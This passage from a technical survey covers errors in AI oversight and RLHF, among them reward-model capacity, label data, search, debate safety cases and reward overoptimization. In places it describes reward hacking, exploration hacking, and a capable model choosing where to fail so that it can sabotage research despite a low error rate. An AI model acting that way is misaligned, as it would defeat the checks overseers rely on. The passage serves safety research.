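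Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. This holds for both the true reward and the proxy. In the two-answer example, the minimum time is about 14 times as long for the second pair of scores. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so training can't speed up quickly. *MMR1* (2025) proves the complementary result that, for a simple policy gradient algorithm, higher reward variance guarantees more expected improvement per step.

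A second theorem compares two reward models on one prompt. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives almost the same score to all the likely ones, so training can be arbitrarily slow. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest, and training finds that answer in a time inversely proportional to its starting probability. With 1,000 possible answers, the second model may rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly, yet its approximation gap is small because its exact optimum is a good answer.

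To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They varied how many of the proxy's training comparisons came from the starting policy and how many from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy with low variance by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half the prompts. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

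| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, all comparisons from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Across the six proxies, the gain in gold reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with variance was only 0.41. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain well in both cases, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.89. Six proxies are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

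The low-variance proxy is weaker evidence about search than it looks. On the half of the prompts where rewards were scaled down, two answers whose rewards were one standard deviation apart end up about a thousandth of a standard deviation apart. With the experiment's KL coefficient of 0.05, even the exact optimum changes the odds between them by only about 2%, so perfect search would hardly have improved the policy on those prompts. However, Razin and colleagues report that changing the KL coefficient or the scaling factor made little difference to the trends.

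A policy trained on the gold reward has no approximation or estimation error by the experiment's standard, so any shortfall comes from search. Yet for the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself did.

Accurate reward models do better when the limit is on KL divergence instead of training time, because policies trained with them typically reached a given gold reward with less divergence from the starting policy. A noisy, high-variance proxy may therefore be better for a short run, and an accurate one for a fixed KL limit.

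High variance isn't enough either. In a test of four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise more than it did with the others. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, because variance depends on which answers a policy tends to give.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance, but would also magnify the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples, and it didn't change the results in preliminary tests. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method.

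### What debate training would have to guarantee

A debate judge can also be better than the policies it trains. In their debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues, writing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), make the success of search a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Their research agent works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper before developers reset the datacentre. The developers would have to defend four claims:

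1. Debate training has reached an approximate global equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit $\varepsilon$.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The argument for honesty applies only at equilibrium, so training has to reach it. If the critic never learns to point out a certain kind of flaw, the proposer can keep making arguments that contain it, even though honesty would win if both played well. In the April 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau describes the approach as a middle ground between testing models on examples and formally verifying them. Theory shows that the system is safe once training has converged, and experiments provide evidence that it has.

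Buhl and colleagues break the first claim into three parts. Models with realistic computing power must be able to play the equilibrium, training must have converged, and the point it converged to must be close to a global equilibrium.

Obfuscated arguments can make the first part fail however well training goes. In the version that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes, a dishonest debater splits a question into $q$ subquestions and answers only one of them wrongly. A critic who has to guess has only a one-in-$q$ chance of finding the error.

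The evidence for the third part is the thinnest. Efficient algorithms exist for games small enough to list every strategy in a table, but a debate between language models is far larger. Buhl and colleagues call their focus on exploration hacking as the main danger "mostly a hunch". Training could also get stuck at a poor local equilibrium without the model deliberately avoiding anything.

An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the models aren't missing substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains that classical convergence proofs require the learner to try every action in every situation infinitely often. A 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possibilities, so a language model can try only a tiny fraction of them. Deep reinforcement learning relies instead on heuristics such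 as adding randomness.

Besides freezing one debater and training the other against it, Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for missing exploration:

- Train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Use best-of-n sampling from a trusted model to estimate how much a model should be able to find with more training.
- Use interpretability to work out whether training stopped because it reached equilibrium or because exploration failed.
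- Use singular learning theory, which studies how the loss changes around a trained network's weights, to look for additional data that would change the reward unusually strongly.
- Train models to hack exploration on purpose, and test whether countermeasures work on them.

In a hypothetical use of the best-of-n method, a trusted critic finds a planted flaw in 20% of debates on its first attempt and in 50% when it can make 64 attempts. If a critic of similar ability still finds the flaw in only 25% of debates after long training, it is probably missing reward that it could have found. The test can't detect a missed strategy if the trusted model never finds it.

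Buhl and colleagues expect a robust guarantee to need new techniques that examine a model's internals. But the goal is easier to state than the absence of scheming, because it concerns reward that a model could have earned and didn't. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* explains that even if every policy that maximizes the reward is safe, a model that avoids the maximum can behave in other ways. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists as open questions whether theory can detect a local minimum and whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to honest play.

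Developers could also reward exploration directly. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing exploration bonuses fail when training includes a KL penalty, because they favour answers that the starting policy already gives often. The paper's replacement bonus raises the score of rarely tried answers, and it beat ordinary training in the paper's experiments. This optimistic approach, the opposite of pessimism, helps when search is the main limit, but it can push the policy towards the reward model's worst mistakes when the main limit is coverage.

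Even successful training would leave some errors. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, errs on 0.1% of them, and needs ten bad actions in one run to sabotage the research. If errors are independent, the chance of at least ten in a run is about one in nine million. But UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to fail. At the same average error rate, 10,000 runs would contain 10,000 errors, and the model could put ten in each of 1,000 runs. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on how errors cluster as well as on how often they occur.

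### Reward errors that help training

So far, better search has meant getting closer to the overseer's optimum. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask what a wrong reward does along the way. They start from a rule for how policy gradient changes the policy. In the simplest case, where learning about one answer reveals nothing about another, the log-weight $\theta_y$ that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate

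$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains weight if it beats the average, but the gain is multiplied by how often the policy already gives it. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore grow faster than a rare answer that is much better. The effect of a reward error depends on the answer's score and on its starting probability.

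| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to give the bad answer |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
| An answer gets a wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer the starting policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
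| A common mediocre answer gets a low score | Can help the policy find the best answer |

Suppose a policy chooses between three answers. The rewards below come from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, and the starting probabilities are invented. The last two columns show each answer's initial rate of change under the formula, first with the true reward and then with a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1.

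| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | Rate with true reward | Rate with wrong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.144 | −0.018 |
| Bad | −1 | 0.09 | −0.148 | −0.002 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's weight initially grows 40 times as fast as the best answer's. In the equation's solution, the best answer's probability falls below 0.1% before it starts to recover, and it takes about 6,000 units of time to reach 90%, where one unit is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With the wrong proxy, the best answer reaches 90% after about 35 units.

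Shang and colleagues prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. If the best answer's starting probability is $p$, the time needed grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward, but no faster than $p^{-1}$ with the wrong proxy. Initial reward variance doesn't explain the result, because in the example it is 0.27 with the true reward and 0.04 with the proxy. Training on the true reward stalls later, when the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time and the variance falls below 0.001.

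Before it helps, the wrong proxy makes the policy worse for nearly 30 units. Average true reward falls from 0.64 to about 0.47 because the bad answer also becomes more likely. A developer who stopped then would conclude that the error was harmful. The error also hurts best-of-n sampling. With 100 samples, choosing by the true reward gives an average of 0.93, while choosing by the proxy gives 0.87, because the proxy doesn't distinguish mediocre answers from bad ones when none of the samples is a best answer. Whether an error helps therefore depends on the search method and when it stops.

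The theory assumes exact gradients and a single prompt. Its main theorem also assumes that answers share no features, which is false for a neural network. Shang and colleagues show that shared features can change the conclusion. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may help the policy reach the best one, and scoring it low may do harm. If the two answers change the network in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best one.

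An experiment with partial credit suggests that policies get stuck in practice. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only if the model followed both. When one instruction started out much easier, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some cases, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed. An all-or-nothing reward gives a model hardly anything to learn from if the model almost never follows both instructions at the start.

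The classification isn't yet good at predicting which reward model will work best. Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors that are probably harmless, and tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

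### How long a flawed reward stays harmless

An overseer's mistakes do no harm if the policy never finds the answers the overseer wrongly favours. This protection can be fragile, as in the emoji example, where the reward model scores a harmful answer with emoji slightly above a refusal and the starting policy gives that answer one time in a thousand.

Under the same equation, with no KL penalty, the policy refuses about 99% of the time after 50 units. The emoji answer's probability falls to about eight in a million, so a developer who looked at 10,000 answers would probably see none. But the emoji answer still has the highest score, and it takes over after about 1.5 million units. Its probability stays below 1% until roughly the last 600 units. A real run would probably end long before that, or never sample the answer again. Best-of-n sampling with 1,000 draws would pick the emoji answer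 63% of the time with no training. The two cases have the same overseer and starting policy, and differ only in the search.

Slow search therefore postpones this failure without removing its cause. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare answers holds only for a limited training time. It ensures that wrong scores change the policy by at most 1% only if the affected answers' total starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. If the scores are off by at most one point and features have unit length, the threshold is about one in a million after one unit of training time and one in 24 billion after two. This is a worst-case bound, and harmful answers usually take much longer to emerge, but any claim that an error is harmless based on this bound still has to state for how long.

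Razin and colleagues saw the same reversal in their experiments. The proxies that beat the gold reward early on levelled off sooner, and with enough training the gold reward could fall. Stopping training in time would avoid the decline, but Kenton and colleagues point out that developers can't tell when reward hacking begins, or which version of the model is best, without correct answers to check against.

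A KL penalty can do more than delay the failure, because it changes the optimum. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exact optimum in the emoji example gives the emoji answer only about 0.3% of the time, however long training lasts. The penalty works here only because the emoji answer's learned score is so close to a refusal's.

Another option is to prefer flat maxima of the proxy, where small changes to a policy's parameters barely lower its proxy reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that small changes to the policy's actions also barely lower the proxy reward at such a maximum, assuming that rewards change gradually with the action. Seeking flat maxima might steer a policy away from a trick that depends on exact wording, but it wouldn't help if the overseer misjudges a whole region of similar answers.

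Exploration guarantees would remove the protection that slow search provides against a judge's blind spots. Thorough exploration brings the debaters closer to honest play if the judge reliably rewards correct answers, but it also helps them find any blind spot sooner. The strongest evidence that search decides the outcome concerns what a policy learns in a limited run, and the outcome depends more on the overseer as search improves.

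## The objection that the three errors cannot be separated

The cases for capacity, data and search all depend on developers being able to tell the three errors apart, and there are reasons to doubt that they can. Optimization changes which answers the overseer has to judge, so search may alter the other two errors. The size of each error may depend on the order in which developers count them. And people may have no precise goal to measure any of them against.

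### Optimization changes what the overseer has to judge

As training moves the policy, the overseer has to score answers unlike those it learned from. In the curve-fitting example, the best straight line for $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1 had a mean squared error of about 0.0056. Suppose $x$ is some property of an answer, such as its length, and optimization pushes it to between 1 and 2. The old line's mean squared error there is about 1.34. Nearly all of that error comes from fitting the line in one range and using it in another. A different straight line, $y=3x-13/6$, fits the new range exactly as well as the old line fitted the old one, and even unlimited data from the old range would still give the old line.

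The oversight split puts this loss in the approximation gap, which depends partly on which answers people compare. Either a richer overseer (here, one with an $x^2$ term) or labels from the new range can reduce the gap, so a large approximation gap doesn't prove that the overseer lacks capacity. The gaps have definite sizes only once developers specify which answers people compare and how large the KL budget is. Once they do, $V(\pi_F)$ already includes the harm that the overseer's errors do at the optimum.

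This fix stops working when developers collect labels during training. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that features the reward model overrates can then become more common in the answers people label, while features it underrates can disappear. Once the policy stops giving varied answers, new labels may not correct the mistake. Because the training method helps determine the data, changing the method changes every policy except the ideal one. An experimenter can keep the data fixed by reusing the comparisons from one run with a different training method, but developers who collect fresh labels can't separate the errors so cleanly.

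Evaluation also mixes the errors. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often judge a reward model by training a policy on it and looking at the policy's answers. The result depends on the algorithm, the policy network and the amount of compute as well as on the reward model.

### The order of attribution

Suppose the overseer's score for an answer is the true reward plus two independent errors, one from its blind spots and one from its small sample of labels. Under the starting policy, the true reward and both errors follow normal distributions with the same variance. Within the KL budget, the exact optimum for a perfect overseer would raise the true reward by 10 points. Training gets only a fraction $t$ of the way to the optimum. The gain in true reward is then

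$$\frac{10\,t}{\sqrt{1+a+e}},$$

where $a$ and $e$ are the variances of the blind-spot error and the sampling error, relative to that of the true reward. With $a=e=1$ and $t=0.5$, the gain is 2.89, so the shortfall is 7.11. The table shows three ways to divide it.

| Error | Loss if it were the only error | Gain from removing it alone | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | 2.93 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
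| Estimation | 2.93 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Search | 5.00 | 2.89 | 3.81 |

Of the table's columns, only the last adds up to the shortfall. The oversight split also adds up to it, but it counts approximation first, then estimation, then search, which gives 2.93, 1.30 and 2.89. The blind spots and the small sample are equally bad by construction, yet this split attributes more than twice as much of the shortfall to approximation as to estimation.

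Counting the errors in a different order would reverse that, and neither order is more correct. A developer deciding what to fix next needs to know the gain from removing one error alone, which is only 0.65 for either flaw in the overseer. Removing both flaws would gain 2.11, more than three times as much. The developer cannot work out these gains from three numbers that add up to 7.11.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found the same problem in published research on neural networks. Test error often peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. The peak comes from variance between runs with different random initial parameters and training samples. An earlier analysis first subtracted the variance explained by the sample alone and called the rest "variance due to optimization".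 That remainder becomes infinite at the peak, so optimization looks responsible. Subtracting the variance explained by the initial parameters first makes sampling look responsible instead.

Adlam and Pennington avoid the choice by giving the overlap its own term:

$$V=V_P+V_D+V_{PD}.$$

Here $V_P$ is the variance explained by the initial parameters alone, $V_D$ is the variance explained by the data alone, and $V_{PD}$ is the variance they explain only in combination. Only $V_{PD}$ is infinite, so removing either source of randomness removes the peak. The calculation uses a simplified network whose first layer stays random, and "optimization" there means random initialization rather than training that stops too soon. Still, researchers who run oversight experiments can report interactions in the same way.

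### Goals without a precise statement

Every gap in the oversight split depends on the true reward, which may not exist. Casper and colleagues argue that even one person's values depend on context and change over time, so a reward function may be the wrong way to represent them. A single reward for many people is even harder to justify. In the studies they cite, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.

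In one of their examples, the size of the error depends on the standard used to measure it. Evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model learns to favour it. If the standard is what the majority prefers, choosing A is no error. If the standard is the evaluators' average score, choosing A loses 3 points. If the standard is true value and B is always worth 10, choosing A loses 9.

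This objection is weak for mathematics problems with an answer key. For other tasks, developers can calculate the gaps under several defensible standards and check whether the same gap is largest under each. If it isn't, the disagreement is about what the system is for, which experiments on reward models cannot settle.

Some measurements don't need a standard. Developers can fit the reward model to a fresh sample of labels and see how much the resulting policy changes, or train for longer and see how much the proxy reward rises. These show how far estimation and search move the policy, but not whether the change is an improvement. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *The Hot Mess of AI* when they asked models open-ended safety questions. They could measure how much a model's answers varied between attempts, but they couldn't measure bias because they had no correct answer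 to compare them to.

### From unavoidable error to a limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues use the classical three-way split to argue that developers must limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They begin with the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" that training produces a model that does as well on its objective as any function could. In practice none of the three errors is zero, so the assumption almost surely fails, however well developers chose the objective.

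Maier and colleagues treat misspecification, or having the wrong objective, as a separate problem from the three errors. If the objective is only a proxy for what developers intend, bounding the three errors doesn't bound how far the result is from what they intend. A reward model learned from human feedback has both kinds of problem. The oversight split has no category for misspecification and counts a blind spot that annotators share as approximation error, which Maier and colleagues wouldn't do. Their own boundary isn't sharp either, since they note that a finite sample changes the objective that training pursues, so estimation error can also count as misspecification.

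Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, or how often very large discrepancies occur.

For example, suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the discrepancy between the proxy and the true value has the same distribution, the top 1% of candidates by the proxy have an average true value of 1.9 and the top 0.1% have 2.4, so selecting harder still helps. Now suppose the proxy is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000 and overrates the other by 100 points. The top 1% then have an average true value of 2.4, but the top 0.1% are all overrated candidates, whose average true value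 is 0.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know this tail for a general-purpose system, because nobody can write down the goal. Human preferences also leave many ways for a discrepancy to grow, so they consider the harmful case a plausible default. They add that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources, so strong optimization would favour systems that resist control. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that a "principled limit" on optimization is necessary. Developers could impose one by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

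In the decomposition at the start of this argument, Maier and colleagues mistakenly label all three errors as non-negative. They measure the errors on the whole population of cases, where stopping short of the best fit to the sample can improve the result, as in the curve-fitting example. Two sets of teaching materials, *Introduction to Machine Learning* and Rosenberg's *Excess Risk Decomposition* (2018), say explicitly that optimization error can be negative.

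Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analyse an extreme case. The model has enough parameters to separate the training labels perfectly, so gradient descent increases its weights without limit. Its predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the loss on each misclassified new case keeps growing. They prove that the excess risk goes to infinity if training runs to convergence, but goes to zero if it stops early. The optimization error of stopping early, which is the early-stopped model's risk minus the converged model's risk, is therefore minus infinity.

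Most of Maier and colleagues' argument still holds after the correction. They say that any single nonzero error refutes the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, which isn't strictly true, because a search error of −0.02 can cancel an estimation error of +0.02. But exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and the total can't fall below zero. The steps about misspecification and tails don't depend on the signs of the three errors. Maier and colleagues also list early stopping as a source of error and then recommend it as a safeguard, which is odd without the correction.

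The argument's weaker step is inferring that optimization should be limited because its breaking point is unknown. If nobody can locate that point, they can't tell whether a given limit is below it. KL budgets and early stopping are already limits, and Maier and colleagues don't say how tight they should be. A limit that is too tight gives up true reward, as stopping early does in the four-answer example when the overseer is right. The theorems also cover only particular families of distributions, and the worst outcome they allow, an expected value that falls without bound, is impossible if the goal has a minimum value. The argument is still a reason for caution where mistakes would be irreversible.

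### One failure under six divisions

Researchers have divided the failures of trained systems in several other ways. The robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and the ball is a convenient test case because everyone agrees on what happened.

| Division | Categories | Where the robot hand belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight split | Approximation, estimation, search | Approximation |
| Classical errors plus misspecification | Approximation, estimation, optimization, wrong objective | Wrong objective |
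| Outer and inner alignment | Training objective differs from the intention (outer); model's own goal differs from the training objective (inner) | Outer |
| Goodhart's law | Regressional, extremal, causal, adversarial | At least three of the four |
| Stages of RLHF | Human feedback, reward model, policy | Human feedback |
| Bias and variance | Consistent errors, errors that vary between attempts | Bias, if the hand hovers every time |

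The terms outer and inner alignment come from work by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), including *The Inner Alignment Problem*. They were concerned with trained models that do their own planning and might plan for something other than the training objective. Their categories include a case much like a negative search gap. A cleaning robot that wants to minimize the amount of stuff in existence cleans well as long as it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist.

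Alex Turner objects to this division in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*. Turner argues that nobody has found, or needs, an objective for any real-world task that would be safe for a capable system to maximize. In his view, a reward is a tool for shaping a network and doesn't have to resemble the result, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. A system that cares about its evaluations will also look for ways to fool the evaluator, so making it care about them creates a problem that developers then have to solve. Turner quotes Paul Christiano, who says that one generally can't sort the parts of a system into outer and inner alignment. Christiano mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan of finding a good objective and then building a system that adopts it.

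Turner's objection also applies to the oversight split, because the split uses exact optima as benchmarks. Suppose the ideal policy is worth 10, the exact optimum for the reward is worth 2, and training reliably produces a policy worth 9. The approximation gap is 8 and the search gap is −7. The two gaps correctly sum to the total loss of 1, but a developer who tried to fix the largest gap would be repairing a reward that already works. Shang and colleagues' helpful reward errors are mild cases of this. The benchmark matters more if later training, or a more capable policy, would get closer to the exact optimum.

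*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart failure. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal kind, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, and in the adversarial kind, an agent with other goals breaks it. The robot hand case is extremal if hovering was rare before training, causal because the hand changed what the evaluators saw without grasping anything, and adversarial if one regards the policy as an agent responding to an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together.

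These kinds describe how a proxy fails more than what would fix it. Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal kind covers both approximation and estimation error. It includes a low-degree polynomial that fits well only because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, as in the straight-line example, and it also includes relationships learned from too few observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, which is close to the question of coverage. The kinds can also be hard to tell apart in data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing for length is then a causal failure, but they expected it to look much like a regressional one in their experiments.

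Casper and colleagues' division by stage is the most practical, because each stage has its own staff, data and code. They also classify each problem as tractable or as fundamental to RLHF, and they count the robot hand's problem as tractable, since it comes from evaluators seeing only part of the situation. But an error in one stage can have its cause in another. For example, they list a problem with the pretrained model under the policy. If that model's confident answers tend to be correct, the reward model learns to reward confidence. The overseer makes that mistake, but its cause is in the starting policy.

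Hägele and colleagues instead ask one trained model the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the error of its average answer, variance is the spread around that average, and "error-incoherence" is the share of the total error due to variance. In tests of models from 2025, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer. It was lower for larger models on easy questions and tended to be higher for them on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

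This isn't evidence that overseers matter less, because Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification, and they expect bias from a wrong objective to dominate where the objective is poor. A flawed overseer can also cause variance. In the four-answer example, the policy that gives only confident answers is right 80% of the time. The cause is approximation error, but much of the resulting error is variance. Taking the most common of many answers would usually fix it without changing the overseer, a remedy the three-way split wouldn't suggest.

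Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, show that for squared error and a broad class of similar losses, bias is approximation error plus one part of estimation error, and variance is optimization error plus the other part. Bias and variance therefore can't be equated with approximation and estimation error, even in the classical setting, where variance means variation between models trained on different samples. The part of estimation error that belongs to bias can be negative, because an average of fitted models may lie outside the family. For example, the average of two functions with one step each can have two steps. In their test with regression trees, bias fell to zero while approximation error remained, so low bias doesn't prove that a family is rich enough.

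### Choosing experiments with an imperfect split

A split can help someone decide what to change even if it isn't unique. Rosenberg gives an example with decision trees that classify points on either side of a diagonal line. Even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time. With 1,024 training examples, increasing the tree's depth from 4 to 8 cut approximation error from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2, but raised estimation and search error together from 1.9 points to about 6. With 8,192 examples, the deeper tree's estimation and search error together fell to 1.9 points, and it was wrong 12.1% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the shallower tree trained on 1,024 examples.

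Rosenberg never separates estimation error from search error, but the results still show that a deeper tree was worthwhile only with more data. Changing only the depth, or only the amount of data for the shallow tree, would not have revealed this.

Adlam and Pennington's terms are similarly useful. If one trains networks with every combination of $k_P$ sets of initial parameters and $k_D$ training samples, then averages their predictions, the variance becomes

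$$\frac{V_P}{k_P}+\frac{V_D}{k_D}+\frac{V_{PD}}{k_Pk_D}.$$

Suppose $V_P=1$, $V_D=4$ and $V_{PD}=100$, for a total of 105. Averaging over ten sets of parameters reduces the total to 14.1, and averaging over ten samples of the data reduces it to 11.4. Both help greatly because both shrink the shared term, $V_{PD}$, so there is no need to assign that term to either the parameters or the data. Away from the peak, where the shared term is small, the choice between varying the parameters and varying the data matters more. In their model, varying the parameters is usually more efficient for narrow networks and varying the data for wide ones.

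For oversight, the corresponding experiment would change the overseer, the labels and the training method one at a time and then in combination, while holding the KL budget and the standard of success constant. It would measure the gain from each change and each combination without assigning the shortfall to three causes. Its results would hold only for the starting point the experimenters chose. In the example with normal distributions, removing the blind spots gains 0.65 points when the sampling error is present and training stops halfway, but 2.93 points when neither is true.

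## Reward model experiments that vary capacity, data and optimization

Experiments with gold models can show whether a larger reward model, more labels or more optimization most improves the final policy. Gao and colleagues established this approach in 2022. For best-of-n sampling, they tried every combination of reward model size and data size, which comes close to varying all three factors together, as the three-way split requires.

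### Gold reward rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues tracked the gold reward as optimization moved a policy away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends back down. Each method has its own values of both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha$ fixed, halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at the peak and the gain there. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

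They found these formulas by trying several. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

The curves are averages, and results on single prompts are less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer a small proxy scored highest among 10 samples was "A sponge". Among 100 samples it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score than the sponge. Among 30,000 it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model also scored above the sponge, so the gold model can be wrong too.

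Gao and colleagues varied capacity by changing the proxy's size while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly linearly, with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ worked for all sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore did little to increase the early gains, but it made the decline later and more gradual.

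More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow a comparably clean curve. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues note that other internal results contradicted this. Performance depended on the number of different comparisons. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, close to the 0.693 expected from random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

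A smooth trend is easier to extrapolate than an uneven one, but its smoothness doesn't show how large the gains are or how much they cost. The uneven curve for labels is therefore not evidence that they matter less than model size.

A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from the same proxy than the smaller policy did, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

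Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the value of fresh labels. If developers split a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model before each, the predicted gold reward rises by $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant across stages and that the distances add up. Nobody had tested the prediction, and it must fail for large $k$. Still, it suggests that relabelling helps most with the part of the loss that $\beta$ describes, which they attribute mainly to answers unlike the training data.

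The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. A curve quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the results probably aren't strong evidence for either exact form. Smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, also relied more on simple features such as length.

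### How much reward a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the achievable reward depends on the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues answered with a bound:

$$\Delta(\pi)\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\Delta(\pi)$ is how much higher the average true reward is under the policy $\pi$ than under the starting policy, $K$ is the KL budget and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the probability that any given answer would suit the prompt. If $p$ is high, comparisons people made for one prompt are useful for many others, so $p$ is a rough proxy for how well labels generalize.

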